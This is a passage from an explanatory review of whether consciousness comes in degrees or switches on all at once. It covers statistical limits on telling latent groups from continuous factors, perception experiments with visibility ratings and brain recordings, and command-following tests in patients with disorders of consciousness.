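More tests of the same kind couldn't help us choose between these descriptions, because they predict the same result for every such test. At best, the pattern of results shows the structure of whatever the markers respond to. We would need a theory of consciousness to determine whether consciousness *is* that quantity or begins at a certain amount of it.

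### Why correlations cannot separate groups from scales

Many markers, such as the size of a brain wave, produce a score rather than just a pass or fail. Scores contain more information, but their correlations still cannot show whether the hidden variable behind them is continuous or divided into groups.

Statisticians have two standard models for this situation. In a latent class model, people belong to hidden groups. In a factor model, they differ continuously along one or more hidden dimensions, called factors. In the simplest factor model, each score is a fixed average, plus the person's position on the factor multiplied by a number called the loading, plus random error. If we measure the factor in units that give it a variance of 1, the covariance of two scores is the product of their loadings.

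The two-group formula is also a product, with one part for each measure. It works for scores as well as pass–fail tests if we replace the difference in pass rates with the difference between the groups' average scores. We can therefore build a factor model that matches any two-group model by setting each measure's loading to √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the groups' averages on that measure.

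For example, suppose half the people are conscious and score two points higher on average than the unconscious people on each of several measures. The covariance of any two measures is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. If there are instead no groups, but every measure has a loading of 1 on a continuous factor, the covariance is also 1 × 1 = 1. With the same amount of random error, the correlations are identical too, no matter how many people or measures a study includes.

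The statistician David Bartholomew showed in 1987 that this holds more generally. Lubke and Neale (2006) explain in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors* that a model with any number of groups implies covariances of the same form as a model with one fewer factor than there are groups. If a population consisted of six groups, they add, an analysis that looked only for factors would probably find five that fitted well. They cite an illustration in *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994), by Molenaar and von Eye.

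Suppose some patients have no experiences, others have rich experiences they can't act on, and others have rich experiences and good control over their actions. A researcher who looked only at correlations between markers might report two continuous dimensions of consciousness, even though each patient belonged to one of three distinct types.

### How many tests would it take?

We cannot work out how accurate two pass–fail tests are from their results alone. The results come in four combinations, but only three of their shares can vary freely because all four must add up to 100%. But the two-group model has five unknowns: the share of people who are conscious, two sensitivities and two specificities.

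In the first example, 28.5% of people passed both tests, 16.5% passed only test 1 and 11.5% passed only test 2. We assumed that 50% of people were conscious and that both tests had a specificity of 90%. But the same results would occur if about 63% were conscious, neither test ever passed an unconscious person, and the sensitivities were about 71% and 63%. Out of 1,000 people, 565 would pass at least one test in either case, but 95 of them would be unconscious under the first set of assumptions and none under the second.

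A third test solves this problem if its errors are also independent. Three tests have eight combinations of results, so seven shares can vary freely, matching the model's seven unknowns. As long as every test does better than chance, researchers can work out the accuracy of each test and the size of the two groups without an independent check on who is conscious.

The calculation divides people into two groups, but it cannot establish what distinguishes them. Someone still has to argue that the groups are conscious and unconscious people, rather than people who are awake and people who are asleep.

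Three tests also leave almost no way to check whether there are two groups. Three error-free tests of a single scale, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, fit a two-group model perfectly. The fitted model would put the boundary at 0.5 and give the middle test an error rate of zero. A two-group model can't perfectly fit four such tests with thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Wherever the boundary goes, at least two of the other thresholds lie on the same side of it, so the results of those two tests will be associated within that group, which violates the model's assumption of local independence.

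Four tests provide fifteen shares for nine unknowns, so the simple two-group model can fail to fit the data. If it does, a defender of the all-or-nothing view can reply that some of the tests have a common source of error, such as deafness. Each common source adds another unknown, and researchers need more tests, or a separate check on patients' hearing, to test that reply.

### Peaks, slices and fitted models

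The full set of scores can sometimes distinguish groups from scales, even though correlations cannot. The most obvious sign of two groups is a graph of scores with two peaks, but two groups often produce only one. If the groups are equally large and each has bell-shaped scores with the same spread, two peaks appear only when the averages are more than two standard deviations (a common measure of spread) apart. Lubke and Neale note that when the averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart, the combined scores still look like a single bell curve.

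Two peaks can also appear without two groups. A study that included only alert volunteers and patients in deep comas would find two peaks on most measures, because it left out everyone in between. A marker might also jump from low to high while the property it tracks rises smoothly, as a smoke alarm goes from silent to loud while the smoke gradually thickens.

The psychologist Paul Meehl developed taxometrics, a set of techniques for finding hidden categories that may have no visible gap between them. One technique sorts people by their scores on one measure, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance of two other measures within each slice.

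The two-group formula explains why this helps. Nearly everyone with a very low score on the first measure belongs to one group, and nearly everyone with a very high score belongs to the other. The middle slices contain a mixture. If the other two measures were the tests from the first example, their covariance would be about 0.02 in a slice where 5% of people were conscious, 0.105 where half were, and 0.02 where 95% were. A graph of the covariances would peak in the middle. If people instead varied along a continuous scale and their scores followed a bell curve, the graph would be roughly flat.

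The technique works best with graded scores. Two pass-fail tests with similar thresholds can produce a peak even on a continuous scale, because nearly everyone at the bottom fails both and nearly everyone at the top passes both.

The all-or-nothing view also allows covariances to persist at the top of the scale. They disappear there only if conscious people's results vary independently, and Hohwy, for one, combines a sharp boundary with large differences among conscious people. If some conscious people have a much wider range of experience than others, tests of that range will correlate even when everyone tested is conscious. Evidence against the simplest two-group model is therefore not by itself evidence against a sharp boundary.

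A more flexible approach is to fit several models to the full data and compare them. Lubke and Neale tested this approach on simulated data whose true structure they knew. They created 100 data sets for each of several structures, with ten measures and usually about 200 people in each group. They fitted models with groups, models with factors, and mixed models with factors inside groups, then chose between them using criteria that reward a close fit and penalise complexity.

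When the data came from two groups three standard deviations apart, the widely used Bayesian information criterion selected the right model 97% of the time. When the groups were only 1.5 standard deviations apart, it never did, and on average it favoured a single continuous factor. There were still signs that this was wrong, because the factor explained only 2% to 23% of the variation in people's scores on each measure. When the data did come from a single factor, the criterion selected the right model 93% of the time.

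Researchers who considered only one kind of model would have gone wrong more often. Lubke and Neale found that fitting only groups to data from a single continuous factor would have led them to pick three groups. Larger samples did not prevent this kind of error. In one set of simulations with two groups and continuous variation within each, fitting only simple groups produced four in the largest samples. So a large study that reports several "levels" or "types" of consciousness is weak evidence that they exist unless the researchers also tried a continuous model.

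The simulated data were also easier to analyze than real data, because they met all the models' assumptions. Lubke and Neale warn that when scores within a group are not bell-shaped, the analysis can find groups that do not exist. For instance, two or three overlapping bell curves may fit a lopsided continuous distribution better than a single curve does.

In *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011), Halpin, Dolan and colleagues explain that the two-group and one-factor models can imply the same covariances but are not interchangeable when fitted to all the scores. If the scores come from one continuous, bell-shaped factor, the fitted two-group model predicts covariances that are too low. Researchers who found this in data on consciousness would have a reason to suspect that consciousness is graded.

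### Mixed structures

A hidden variable can have features of both groups and scales, though these methods often treat the two as alternatives. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, say that a structure is like a category if its members are alike and differ in kind from non-members. It is like a dimension if people within each category vary and the categories differ only in degree. They say that a structure can mix the two, and that it can be more or less like a category.

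Hohwy's combination of views would be a mixture of this kind, since only members of the conscious group would vary. The "luminous penny" view is harder to place. People just above its sharp boundary might have the same test results as people with no consciousness, so even excellent data could look continuous.

In *Kinds versus continua*, Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) review statistical models that psychologists use to ask whether mental disorders are separate categories or extremes of normal variation. They conclude that a disorder could be both or neither. Some of the models allow a person to belong partly to one category and partly to another. Partial membership is probably the closest statistical counterpart to a borderline case of consciousness, though someone who is 60% in one category has a definite position, while a borderline case need not have one.

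Borsboom and colleagues also discuss models in which the symptoms of a disorder affect one another and the whole system changes over time. The change may be gradual for one person and abrupt for another. If consciousness works like this, one patient might drift into unconsciousness under an anaesthetic while another loses consciousness suddenly. Measuring many patients only once would mix the two patterns together. Borsboom and colleagues recommend following individuals over time and using experiments to change their condition. To study consciousness this way, researchers could show the same person a slightly stronger stimulus on each trial, or slowly raise the dose of an anaesthetic, and record whether the markers change smoothly or jump, and whether they do so together.

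## Does conscious perception switch on or grow gradually?

In many experiments, psychologists show the same person a stimulus at slightly different strengths. Most of these experiments test whether awareness of a single flashed word, digit or shape begins abruptly. The results would not show whether patients or animals differ in their degree of consciousness. But healthy adults can say after each trial what they saw, so researchers can compare a person's reports, accuracy and brain activity over hundreds of trials.

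These experiments need a stimulus that people see on some trials and miss on others. One way to do this is masking, in which a second image follows so soon after the first that people don't see the first. People easily see a digit that appears for 16 milliseconds if nothing follows it for a tenth of a second. If letters appear around the digit almost immediately afterward, people usually see only the letters. Researchers can vary the delay in small steps and record the delay at which people begin to report the digit.

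The other common method is the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets if it comes about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the first. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* (2024) describes a common explanation, in which the brain first processes the features of many images at once but then has to pass each target through a bottleneck before the person can remember or respond to it. If the first target is still in the bottleneck, the second has to wait, and the next image in the stream may replace it.

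### Ratings at the two ends of the scale

Global workspace theory predicts that awareness of the second target in the attentional blink starts abruptly, because ignition either happens or does not. Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene tested this in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004). Volunteers looked for target words and rated how visible each one was by moving a cursor along a bar with 21 positions, labeled only at the ends as "not seen" and "maximal visibility".

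The volunteers could have put the cursor anywhere, but they used the bar as if it had two positions. They either identified a word in the blink as well as they identified words outside it, or did not detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene suggested that the brain's response to the word randomly either grew into sustained activity or died away.

We would expect two clusters of ratings if awareness were all-or-nothing, but ratings can jump even when the experience behind them rises smoothly. The bottleneck suggests another explanation. If people can remember a word only after it passes through the bottleneck, the ratings may show which words reached memory. A viewer might have experienced a word faintly but no longer remembered it when asked.

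### A scale with labels in the middle

Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard let volunteers devise their own scale. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, explain that the volunteers saw very brief coloured triangles, circles and squares and made up categories for how clearly they had seen the shape, colour and position. All five participants in the main experiment ended up with four categories. These became the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which is now a common measure of visibility. Del Pin, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures that influence perception*, give the descriptions that go with the labels:

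- **No experience:** the person has no impression of the stimulus, and any answer is a guess.
- **Brief glimpse** (or "weak experience"): the person feels that something appeared but cannot say anything about it.
- **Almost clear experience:** some aspects are more vivid than others, and the person feels almost certain of the answer.
- **Clear experience:** the experience is unambiguous, and the person has no doubt about the answer.

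People who use this scale often choose the two middle categories. In 2006 Overgaard and colleagues reported that ratings were spread across the scale and argued against Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion. In *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, Windey and Cleeremans (2015) list two results that researchers have taken as support for gradual awareness: a spread of ratings like this, and a steady rise in accuracy or reported clarity as the stimulus lasts longer.

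The two sides had used different scales and different stimuli, and either difference could explain the conflict. Del Pin and colleagues mention a suspicion that the 21-point bar helped produce the two clusters, because its middle positions had no meaningful descriptions. A scale with four labels has the opposite risk of making perception look graded, since people may feel they ought to use every label.

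The scale cannot be the whole explanation, because results also vary within the attentional blink. When Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010) revisited Sergent and Dehaene's finding in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, they found intermediate ratings. According to Del Pin and colleagues, the two clusters disappear when researchers change the difficulty of the task. So even if awareness of words was all-or-nothing in Sergent and Dehaene's task, awareness may not be all-or-nothing in every attentional blink task.

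Christopher Asplund and colleagues avoided ratings by asking people to report the exact colour of the second target. They modelled the errors as a mixture of answers clustered around the right colour and random guesses. When the second target came soon after the first, the share of guesses rose but the cluster became no wider. This looks like all-or-nothing awareness, since people seem either to have seen the colour about as precisely as usual or to have missed it.

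*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability* (2020) argues that a graded signal would give the same result. As a signal weakens, people make more large errors, and a model that allows only for a cluster and random guesses counts many of these errors as guesses. The cluster can widen only up to a limit, and it was already close to that limit when the two targets were far apart. A weaker signal would therefore mainly increase the number of "guesses". The experiment shows that the blink weakens the signal from the second target, but it doesn't show that the signal is either present or absent.

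### Do different levels of accuracy show different levels of awareness?

The middle ratings are informative, because people who report seeing more perform better. Tagliabue, Mazzi and colleagues (2016), in *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception*, showed people faint grey patches for 34 milliseconds, at a brightness they detected about half the time. For each patch, people said whether it was lighter or darker than the background and then rated how clearly they had seen it. The analysis covered 12 of the 20 volunteers, partly because some of the others had too few usable trials for each rating.

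| Rating | Share of trials | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 43% | 51% |
| Brief glimpse | 23% | 73% |
| Almost clear experience | 23% | 86% |
| Clear experience | 12% | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%. People who reported no experience did no better than this, and accuracy rose with each step after that.

The simplest interpretation is that people were more aware of the patch at each step, but an average of 73% could also come from a mix of two kinds of trial. If people knew the answer on 46% of the "brief glimpse" trials and guessed on the rest, they would get another 27% right by luck. The same calculation for "almost clear" trials gives 71% knowledge and 29% guesses. Del Pin and colleagues also raise this possibility, and suggest that on the trials where people knew the answer, they might have known just a single feature that happened to reveal it.

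### When brain signals and reports change together

Brain recordings might show whether something changes abruptly when people start to see a stimulus. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) recorded electrical activity from 12 people's scalps during a masking task. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, and letters appeared around its position 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit first appeared. People compared the digit with 5 and then rated its visibility on a continuous bar.

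Participants' ratings again clustered at the two ends of the bar. Del Cul and colleagues counted a digit as seen if its rating was more than a quarter of the way along the bar. People gave such a rating on 97.4% of trials with the longest delay and 0.3% of trials with no digit. Most of the increase came between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds, and the average threshold was 43.9 milliseconds. Accuracy had a similar threshold, at 40.8 milliseconds. Apart from one unusual participant, people who needed a longer delay to report the digit also needed a longer one to compare it correctly.

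The brain signals behaved in three ways:

- Two early waves, from the first 200 milliseconds or so, hardly changed with the delay.
- Several other waves grew with the delay, but most of their growth came at delays of up to 50 milliseconds, and they did not jump where reports did.
- The P3, the late wave to which the P3b belongs, stayed small at short delays and grew sharply between 33 and 66 milliseconds, as reports did.

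The sharp difference between delays appeared about 270 milliseconds after the digit. Activity then spread quickly through frontal, parietal and temporal areas. At a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, seen and unseen digits evoked the same activity until roughly that moment, then seen digits evoked a stronger response. Only nine people had enough seen and unseen trials for this comparison.

This is good evidence that reports, accuracy and the P3 change at around the same delay, as the workspace theory predicts. But they did not agree on every trial. At delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people did better than chance even with digits they said they had not seen. Unseen digits at 50 milliseconds also evoked a small P3-like wave, which Del Cul and colleagues interpret as a brief response that fell short of ignition. On that interpretation, the late wave is a sign of conscious perception only when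 it exceeds a certain size, and researchers have to choose that threshold.

A steep curve is also weaker evidence for all-or-nothing awareness than it may look, because graded experience can produce one too. Suppose a viewer's experience becomes steadily clearer as the delay increases, but varies a little from trial to trial. If the viewer says "seen" whenever it is clearer than some fixed level, the share of "seen" answers will be near zero at short delays, rise steeply and then level off near 100%. The average size of a brain wave is similarly ambiguous. An average halfway between low and high could mean that the wave was medium-sized on every trial, or large on half of them and almost absent on the others.

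Variation between trials can help separate these possibilities. If a signal has only two sizes, its variance is largest when the two are equally common. Suppose the large signal is 10 units bigger than the small one. If the large signal appears on half the trials, this difference adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25 to the variance, but if it appears on one trial in ten, the difference adds only 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. A graded signal with a constant amount of random noise would have the same variance at every strength.

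In 2021 Sergent and colleagues used variation between trials in this way to study faint sounds. From about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the same sound, brain activity split into two courses, sustained on some trials and not on others. This also happened when people listened without any task. The late activity helped predict what listeners reported, including when the researchers interrupted task-free listening at random moments to ask about their experience. This is better evidence for an abrupt change than an average could provide, and the need to press a button cannot explain it. The results show that something in the brain has two states, but it takes a further argument to show that this is consciousness.

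### When brain signals rise step by step

Other experiments have found no jump. Tagliabue and colleagues also recorded brain activity while people rated the grey patches. Two waves that researchers have linked to awareness grew step by step as ratings rose from "no experience" to "clear experience". One was a negative wave about 300 milliseconds after the patch, and the other was a positive wave that peaked between 510 and 550 milliseconds. The team traced the earlier wave to the left temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and concluded that the content of an experience can arise there without later activity across the frontal areas.

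Some researchers think the earlier wave reflects experience itself and the later one reflects cognitive access to it. If so, experience could be graded even if access were all-or-nothing. But the later wave was also graded in Tagliabue and colleagues' data, so their experiment does not support a split between graded experience and all-or-nothing access. The result also conflicts with the claim that late activity always increases abruptly.

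Barnett, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, compared patterns of brain activity instead of the size of particular waves. They reanalysed data from 17 people who had seen a square or a diamond for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields from their brains. They averaged the patterns of activity for each shape at each of the four ratings, then measured how much these averages differed from one another.

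If the brain registers vividness in degrees, the pattern of brain activity for "no experience" should be more like the one for a weak glimpse than the one for an almost clear experience. If the four ratings are separate categories, all the patterns should differ equally from one another. Barnett and colleagues also tested whether each rating had the same pattern for squares as for diamonds. The best model had graded patterns that were the same for both shapes. It still did best after they removed the effects of the stimulus's contrast, and noise alone could not explain its success.

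However, the losing model does not quite represent the all-or-nothing view. If awareness is all-or-nothing, the three ratings that report some experience should resemble one another and differ from "no experience". None of the four models compared had that pattern. The graded pattern could also come from averaging, if people had seen nothing on some of the trials they rated "weak glimpse". Barnett and colleagues did not claim to have separated vividness from everything that goes with it, such as alertness and accuracy.

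An earlier brain-imaging study, described by Tagliabue and colleagues, suggests that a single scale of strength may not capture how experiences differ. People rated briefly shown stimuli as clear, vague or not perceived. The areas active during clear experiences were less active during vague ones, as a graded view predicts. But vague experiences also involved frontal and insular areas that clear ones did not. This extra activity might come from the effort of deciding what one saw, or it might mean that vague experiences differ from clear ones in kind as well as in strength.

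### Is the late signal about seeing or reporting?

In most of these experiments, people had to judge, remember and rate what they saw, so a late brain wave might reflect any of these activities. To separate these activities from seeing, researchers have recorded brain activity while people looked at stimuli they did not have to report. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and colleagues found that visible stimuli evoked a P3b when people had to report them but not when they didn't.

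This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the P3b is a general marker of conscious perception. If people saw the stimuli in both conditions, the P3b has low sensitivity when people have no reason to report anything. Its jump at the threshold could then show the start of the decision to say "seen". This does not rule out ignition, since the late activity that Sergent and colleagues found in people without a task could be a different sign of it.

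In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test that supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory had helped to design. The researchers used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people, who viewed clearly visible images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theorists had predicted a second burst of ignition when an image disappeared, because the contents of consciousness changed then. The researchers mostly did not find it, and some details of what people saw left little trace in the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory also did badly, because areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised for as long as it had predicted.

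The missing burst is evidence against the idea that ignition accompanies every change in what a person is conscious of. It is much weaker evidence about whether awareness has degrees, because everyone could see the images clearly. To test that, the researchers would have had to make the images harder to see.

### Partial awareness

Sid Kouider and colleagues proposed in 2010 that both sides were partly right. Their partial awareness hypothesis, as Windey and Cleeremans explain it, holds that the brain processes a word at several levels, including its light and dark areas, simple features such as lines, its letters and the whole word. People can become aware of each level separately, but awareness of any one level is all-or-nothing. Someone who has seen two letters of a four-letter word but not the word itself might reasonably choose a middle rating.

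On this hypothesis, perception can seem to grow gradually even though each part of a stimulus is either perceived fully or missed. This also explains middling accuracy, since a person who saw only a curved line would know something about which word had appeared. An awkward consequence is that people who say a stimulus looked faint must have perceived parts of it fully and missed the rest, even if they would describe the whole of it as dim.

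Del Pin and colleagues looked for an illusion that people would not experience if they saw only separate parts. They used three discs with wedges missing, which people see as the corners of a triangle even though its sides aren't drawn. The imaginary sides can make the upper of two equal lines look longer. If the triangle appears only to someone who perceives all three discs, a person who perceives just a fragment should not see the upper line as longer.

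In the first main experiment, 16 people judged which of two lines was longer and rated how clearly they had seen them. The researchers compared displays that produced the triangle with displays in which the discs pointed the wrong way. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the upper of two equal lines, where 1 means that the triangle had no effect. The last column shows how often people would choose the upper line with the triangle if they chose it half the time without it.

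| Rating | Odds ratio | Upper line chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 1.03 | 51% |
| Weak experience | 1.84 | 65% |
| Almost clear experience | 11.21 | 92% |
| Clear experience | 4.42 | 82% |

The triangle affected people's judgements even when they reported only a weak experience. The same happened in another experiment, which used displays designed to remove a possible bias from the first. Del Pin and colleagues conclude that an experience can be weak as a whole, not only because parts of it are missing.

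They acknowledge that this depends on whether people need to perceive every part of the figure for the illusion to work, and earlier findings on this are mixed. People also rated the lines and not the triangle, so someone with a weak experience of the lines may have had a clear experience of the triangle. And the 65% result would also occur if the triangle had its full effect, at 92%, on about a third of the "weak experience" trials and no effect on the rest. The experiment makes a simple version of partial awareness less plausible but does not refute it.

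### Can all-or-nothing parts produce an intermediate experience?

Another attempt to reconcile the two sides concerns experiences that combine hearing and sight. In *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019) simulated simple networks with one area for sound, one for vision and one that combined them. Each area responded weakly until its input approached a certain level, then strongly. According to some theories, consciousness depends on signals passing back from higher areas to lower ones, so the researchers built four versions of the network, in which the combining area sent signals back to both sensory areas, only the sound area, only the vision area or neither.

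Noel and colleagues used the activity in the combined area to calculate how quickly each network would react to a sound and a flash together. The network with both return connections was fastest, those with one were in between, and the one with neither was slowest. They repeated the simulation with 625 sets of values, so the result did not depend on a single set.

They then tested 29 people for ten hours each. On each trial, a faint sound, a faint flash or both came before a touch, and people reported as quickly as they could where they felt the touch. When both cues appeared but people noticed only one, their reaction times were between those for noticing both and noticing neither. Noel and colleagues interpret this as support for graded experience. They do not claim that their networks have experiences.

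The result shows that a system can behave in a graded way even though each of its parts responds abruptly, so gradual changes in behaviour are not enough to infer graded awareness. But it gives less support to graded *experience*. People who heard the sound and missed the flash may have been fully conscious of the sound and not at all conscious of the flash. They would then have been conscious of fewer things, as in the partial awareness hypothesis, without being less conscious of any of them.

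### Colours may fade in while words switch on

Windey and Cleeremans argue that experience of simple features such as colour comes in degrees, while experience of words and numbers is all-or-nothing. Their example is the word "BOW" in red letters made of coloured dots. Someone who perceives 5% of the dots sees the same red as someone who perceives 95% of them, but only someone who perceives enough of every letter sees the word.

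This would explain much of the conflict. Sergent and Dehaene used words and Del Cul and colleagues used digits, and both found abrupt changes. Tagliabue and colleagues asked about the brightness of a grey patch and found gradual ones. Windey and Cleeremans say earlier studies generally divide the same way. However, those studies also differed in their scales, masks and exposure times, which may have contributed to the different results.

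A better test is to give people the same stimuli and change only the question. When Windey and colleagues did this with coloured numbers, both accuracy and visibility rose more abruptly for people who judged the number than for those who judged the colour. In another study, people used the middle ratings more often during the simpler task. A third study compared colours with words and found no such difference in ratings, so the support is mixed.

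The attentional blink also affects simple and complex features differently. Zivony, Shanny and Lamy (2018), in *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink*, found that it interfered more with reports of a target's identity or category than with reports of its colour. People did about equally well on both kinds of report outside the blink, so the difference was not due to colour being easier in general. A person in the blink might therefore see that something was red without seeing what it was, and an experimenter who asked only what it was would record a miss.

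It is less clear that the explanation is about *consciousness* of colours and words. Colours shade into one another in a way that words such as "BAT" and "BOW" do not, so we would expect answers about words to be more abrupt even if awareness worked the same way for both. Windey and Cleeremans base the distinction partly on this difference between the stimuli.

### Ratings as decisions about a continuous signal

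A visibility rating is also a decision, and psychologists have models of how people decide from uncertain evidence. Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2021), in *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence*, tested whether such a model could explain ratings. In their first experiment, 34 people saw a striped square for 8 to 133 milliseconds before a checkerboard replaced it. They said whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical, then used a continuous bar to rate how clearly they had seen them.

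In the model Rausch and colleagues favour, a rating depends on two things. One is the evidence about the direction of the stripes. The other is the overall strength of the stimulus, which people can judge from features that are irrelevant to the question, such as its size. When the evidence favours the answer the person gives, we can write the average strength of the signal behind the rating as

v = (1 − w) × e + w × (s − m)

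Here e is the evidence about the stripes, s is the strength of this stimulus, m is the average strength of all the stimuli, and w is the weight a person gives to strength. Suppose w is 0.5, e is 1 and m is 2. A strong stimulus with s = 3 gives a signal of 1, while a weak one with s = 1 gives a signal of 0. The person has the same evidence about the stripes in both cases but will usually give the strong stimulus a higher rating. The model also includes random noise and cut-off points that turn the signal into a rating.

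This model fitted the ratings better than seven others did. It needs no switch, because every quantity behind a rating is continuous and people give middle ratings when the signal is moderately strong. The comparison shows that a continuous model can describe the ratings well and that people use more than one kind of evidence. But because the other seven models also used graded evidence, it does not show that a model with all-or-nothing awareness of separate features would have done worse.

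Treating ratings as decisions also helps explain why different kinds of report disagree. In earlier experiments by Rausch and Zehetleitner, most people became confident in their answers at a lower stimulus strength than they needed to report seeing anything. Confidence may have a lower cut-off on the same signal, but the two ratings must also differ in some other way, because confidence is more closely related to accuracy than visibility is in some tasks and less closely in others. Rausch and colleagues suggest that visibility may depend more on features of the stimulus that are irrelevant to the task.

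### What does a "brief glimpse" mean?

People who choose "brief glimpse" may have been dimly conscious of the stimulus or fully conscious of something dim, so the disagreement between Fazekas and Overgaard and their critics about faint words also applies to these ratings. Beauny, de Heering and colleagues (2020), in *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images*, argue that current methods cannot distinguish these two possibilities. They therefore reject an earlier proposal to plot reports against stimulus strength and treat a gentle slope as a sign of graded consciousness and a steep one as a sign of all-or-nothing consciousness. People could be fully aware of the picture and still produce a gentle slope by reporting that it was becoming less blurry.

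Beauny and colleagues choose the second description. They hold that being conscious of *more* is different from being *more conscious*, and they assume that information either reaches consciousness or doesn't. In their experiment, 45 people sorted pictures into natural and urban scenes after seeing them for at most 15 milliseconds without a mask. People sorted more pictures correctly than could be explained by the ones they reported seeing. Beauny and colleagues conclude that people can sort pictures without being conscious of what the pictures show. Someone who thinks awareness comes in degrees could reply that people were slightly aware of some of the pictures but didn't think it worth reporting.

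Brain recordings do not settle which description is right, because a weaker brain signal could mean either less awareness of a stimulus or awareness of a weaker stimulus. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which brain processes make a person conscious and which only determine what the person is conscious of.

A "brief glimpse" is also a poor candidate for a borderline case of consciousness. The scale defines it as a feeling that something appeared, so a person who has one is definitely conscious of something. Borderline cases, if there are any, would be among the trials on which people hesitate between "brief glimpse" and "no experience", but the scale makes them choose one.

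## Do markers agree in brain injury, sleep and anaesthesia?

Volunteers in a perception experiment can report whether they glimpsed a word, but patients with severe brain injuries often cannot say anything, and people who are asleep or under an anaesthetic can describe their experiences only afterwards. Researchers have therefore looked for other markers of consciousness in these groups, and these markers often conflict.

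### The bedside examination

Doctors classify patients who have come out of a coma mainly by their behaviour. Patients in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Patients in a minimally conscious state show slight but definite signs of awareness. Those classed as "minus" do things such as following a moving object with their eyes, and those classed as "plus" also obey commands or speak intelligibly. Patients have emerged from this state once they can use common objects properly or answer simple questions about their situation.

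The standard examination is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which has separate scores for hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. *Cerebral Neurovascular Networks May Serve as Potential Targets* describes scoring in which vegetative patients get at most 2 for hearing and 1 for vision. A patient whose eyes follow an object counts as minimally conscious, even without any other deliberate movement.

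Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2017), in *Reforming the Taxonomy in Disorders of Consciousness*, question whether eye movements are a good marker of consciousness, since people control many of them unconsciously. Bedside diagnosis is also unreliable. *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma* cites an estimate that doctors misclassify up to 40% of chronic patients.

### The woman who imagined playing tennis

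In 2006, Adrian Owen's team scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a car accident. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. On some trials a recorded voice told her to imagine playing tennis, and on others to imagine visiting the rooms of her home. Each task lasted 30 seconds and was followed by 30 seconds of rest.

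As in healthy volunteers, the tennis instruction increased activity in her supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, and the other instruction increased activity in areas that people use to find their way around.

Critics thought the words alone might have triggered this activity. In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) gave three reasons to doubt this. Automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds, while hers lasted until the voice told her to rest. The activity was in areas involved in imagining movement and navigation, not in areas that process words. And those areas showed no sustained activity when a healthy volunteer heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything.

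The last result comes from only one volunteer, whose brain was uninjured. Shea and Bayne think an automatic response is very unlikely, but they add that responses in an injured brain might last longer than usual. They accept that the patient never reported an experience, but they don't think this is decisive. Doctors count minimally conscious patients as conscious if they act deliberately, even if they cannot report anything. If she was deliberately imagining tennis, she met the same standard.

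Later patients provided stronger evidence. In a follow-up study, 4 of 23 vegetative patients responded to such instructions, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Bayne and colleagues describe a patient who answered questions such as "Is your father's name Alexander?" by using one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no". The patient answered five of six questions correctly and gave no clear response to the sixth. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, and it is hard to see how an automatic response to the words could do better.

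### A quarter of unresponsive patients, and a third of responsive ones

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. Each patient had a bedside examination and at least one test of whether they could follow commands, using fMRI or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Patients were asked, for example, to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand.

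Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Researchers call this combination cognitive motor dissociation. The 60 included 28 of the 140 patients whom the bedside examination had classified as comatose or vegetative. The other 32 were minimally conscious.

The remaining 112 patients responded to commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, but only 43 of them responded on fMRI or EEG. Since these patients had shown that they could understand and respond, the brain tests appear to have missed the other 69, giving a sensitivity of roughly 38% for the ability to follow commands. In small groups of healthy volunteers (5 to 16 people), 70% to 100% responded.

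Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. A patient can squeeze a hand in a moment, but the brain tests require minutes of sustained attention and memory. The centres also set strict statistical standards to avoid false positives, which makes real responses easier to miss. Patients' condition often varies from day to day and hour to hour.

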